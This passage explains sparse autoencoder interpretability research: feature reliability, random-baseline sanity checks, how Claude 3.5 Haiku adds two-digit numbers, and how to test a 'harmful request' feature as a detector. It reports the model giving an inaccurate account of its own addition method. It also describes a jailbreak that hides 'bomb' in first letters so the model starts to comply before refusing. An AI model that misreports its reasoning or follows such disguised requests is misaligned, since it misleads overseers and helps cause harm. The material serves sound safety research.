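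Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found that allowing more features to be active at once can also make them unreliable. They studied autoencoders that keep only the *k* highest-scoring features for each input. For features that fire on between 0.5% and 5% of inputs, they measured how often a feature that was active for a text stayed active for a paraphrase of it. The average fell from about 65% to 50% as *k* rose from 32 to 128, while the total number of features made almost no difference. But in the autoencoders of Tian and colleagues, allowing more active features raised sensitivity. Both results may be right, because the two studies used different kinds of autoencoder and Huang and colleagues found the fall in rarer features. Still, it is too early to blame unreliable features on autoencoder size alone.

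Huang and colleagues attribute the loss to how close a feature's score is to the cutoff. A paraphrase changes every score slightly, so a feature just above the cutoff can fall below it. Features nearest the cutoff disappeared after 94% of paraphrases, and those furthest from it after fewer than 1%. When the researchers changed the training to keep features above their closest competitors, sensitivity rose by 8.8 percentage points. The language model did not change, so at least the misses this corrected came from the tool. Some of the other misses may not be errors, since a feature that tracks a particular word should stop responding when a paraphrase replaces that word.

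### Whether trained features beat random ones

A more basic doubt is whether the features correspond to anything in the language model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first trained four kinds of autoencoder on artificial data built from 3,200 known directions. Each data point combined about 20 directions, and some directions were much more common than others. Three kinds of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, and the best recovered 43%. The autoencoders found almost none of the rare directions. Yet all four kinds reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, which many researchers would have taken as a sign of success.

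Nobody has a list of the true features in real language models, so the researchers built partly random autoencoders and ran the usual tests on them. The table compares them with fully trained ones.

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variation reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting from a label which texts activate the feature | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognising a concept, such as a profession, from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
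| Changing one fact about a thing without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the last test, a successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while it still completes "People in Paris speak" with "French".

The results are less damaging than they look, because the "partly random" autoencoders could still learn a lot. The best version started with random directions and could turn them during training, as long as each kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point. A direction can do this and still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a useful direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with any particular target. Autoencoders whose directions could not move at all did clearly worse on two of the tests, reproducing 58% of the variation and scoring about 0.6 for editing facts, but they recognised concepts about as well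 as trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of features, a few will match almost any concept by chance.

The tests may also be too crude to show a difference. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran standard tests repeatedly on the same autoencoder to measure how much the scores varied. On the test of recognising a concept from one feature, two single scores had to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be meaningful, and the gap in the table is only 0.03. For editing facts the threshold was 0.004, so noise can't explain why partly random autoencoders did so well there. Two other common tests could give autoencoders lower scores the longer they trained. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgement on sparse autoencoders.

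Similar scores don't guarantee that two autoencoders trained on the same network find the same features, according to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) compared what the features do. He trained several autoencoders on the same layer of an image network, each from a different random start, and paired each feature with its closest match in another autoencoder. He then removed the feature and its match separately from the network's activity and compared the effects on the network's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two effects was at most half the size of the original feature's effect.

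Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the network, the layer and the size of the autoencoder. None passed when Li shuffled the pairs or used a second autoencoder with fixed random directions. Many features therefore reflect something in the network rather than an accident of one training run, but in the worst case nearly nine in ten had no match that did the same thing. Li didn't test the version of this random control that Korznikov and colleagues found hardest to beat, in which the directions start out random but can change during training.

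Features that fail such a test may still capture something real. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that groups of features can span the same set of directions from one training run to the next, even when the individual features change. Similarly, two maps of a town can use grids at different angles and still agree about where everything is. If features are like grid lines, the network determines which directions a group of them spans but not how the autoencoder divides those directions into features, so we shouldn't expect each feature to match one concept.

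### How a language model adds 36 and 59

The most detailed evidence about exact answers comes from arithmetic. Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024, completes "36 + 59 =". They used features similar to those of sparse autoencoders and followed how each one affected later ones. The model finds the answer by two routes at once:

- **Approximate size:** Some features respond to numbers near 36 and others to numbers near 60. Together they activate a feature for sums near 92.
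- **Last digit:** Other features respond to numbers that end in 6 and to numbers that end in 9. Together they activate a feature for adding a 6 and a 9, which in turn activates one for sums that end in 5.

The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The approximate route doesn't have to be very accurate. If it narrows the answer to the ten numbers from 88 to 97, each last digit occurs exactly once among them, so the last digit from the other route is enough to identify the answer. If it left twenty candidates, such as 80 to 99, both 85 and 95 would fit.

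No step in this process carries a 1 from the units to the tens, because the approximate route already handles the tens. But when asked how it had found the answer, the model described carrying the 1, the method taught in school, which is not what its features had done.

Other language models seem to divide the work similarly. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* reports that they represent numbers partly through wave-like features. A slow wave, which repeats only after many numbers, indicates roughly how large a sum is. A fast wave that repeats every two numbers has one value for all even numbers and another for all odd ones. A single threshold on this wave would separate odd from even without error, as long as the model represents the number accurately.

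The language model's method has something in common with counting and with the grid cells described earlier. It combines a rough signal with one that only has to distinguish a few clearly different cases. The model can therefore reach the exact sum, 95, without a feature that responds only to that number.

Small sums are also one of the few areas where researchers can test every case. There are 10,000 ways to add two whole numbers from 0 to 99, and the researchers plotted feature activity for all of them. A feature that is exactly selective for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, in either order, should be active for 200 of them. But even a perfect score would not rule out a quus-like function for larger numbers.

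Outside these sums, the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 also fired on a table of astronomical measurements and on a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. In both texts, adding such numbers helps predict what comes next. In the table, a measurement that lasted about 39 minutes had started at minute 6, so the next number was likely to end in 5. For the journal, the model had to work out the year of publication. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so adding 36 to 1959 gives the year, 1995. Someone who had labelled the feature "sums with a plus sign" would have wrongly counted both cases as false alarms.

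To test whether the model was adding in the second case, the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9. The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit. So the activation was correct and had looked like a false alarm only because the feature's label was too narrow.

### What the label "harmful request" tells us

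Suppose a company wants to use a feature labelled "harmful request" to detect when someone asks its language model for help with a crime. If the label comes from the passages that activate the feature most, it supports only the conclusion that strong activity often goes with harmful requests. A request could still be harmful when the feature is inactive. Stronger claims need other tests, as the table shows.

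| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| Strong activity often means a harmful request | Read the passages that activate the feature most |
| The feature catches most harmful requests | Measure its hit rate on harmful requests that someone collected without using the feature |
| It rarely fires on anything else | Measure its false alarm rate on ordinary requests and on harmless ones that look similar |
| The model uses it when it refuses | Weaken and strengthen the feature, and see whether refusals change and other answers don't |

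The collection used to measure the hit rate should include different crimes, languages and ways of asking, or it will have the same gaps as the original passages. The most informative examples for measuring false alarms are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a chemistry student's question about poisons or a novelist's about a burglary. Researchers also need many ordinary requests, because harmful ones are rare and even a low false alarm rate could make most warnings wrong. If the feature triggers no warnings on 3,000 randomly chosen harmless requests, its false alarm rate is probably below 0.1%. The company should choose its threshold before running these tests. Otherwise it could report the detector's precision at a high threshold and its hit rate at a low one, when no single threshold would achieve both.

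A high score on the first three tests wouldn't show that the model uses the feature. The feature might track angry language, for example, which often accompanies harmful requests but has no effect on whether the model refuses them. Changing the feature can show whether the model uses it, although a very large change may push the model into a state that never occurs in normal use.

Interventions can also help distinguish a fault in the tool from a fact about the model. In the same study that examined addition, researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a prompt that hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of other words and asked how to make one. The model spelled out the word and began to comply before it refused. Just after it wrote the word, two features that seem to respond to harmful requests were active at only about 30% and 10% of their level for a direct request.

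The autoencoder-like tool might have missed the information, as it did with "short", but there the model still gave the right answer, whereas here its behaviour went wrong too. The researchers then strengthened a feature for making a bomb at the point where the model had written "bomb". This activated the features for harmful requests, and the model could refuse at once. Strengthening features for bombs in general did much less. The features for harmful requests were therefore probably inactive because the model had not yet combined "bomb" with the request for instructions, which a better autoencoder would not have changed.

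If a detector misses something because the information is spread over several features, the company can combine those features or train a simple classifier directly on the model's activity. At identifying first letters, such a classifier did better than the best single feature in every autoencoder that Chanin and colleagues tested. If the miss happens because the model hasn't yet put the information together, no detector reading its activity at that moment can find it, and the company would have to check again after the model has written more of its answer.
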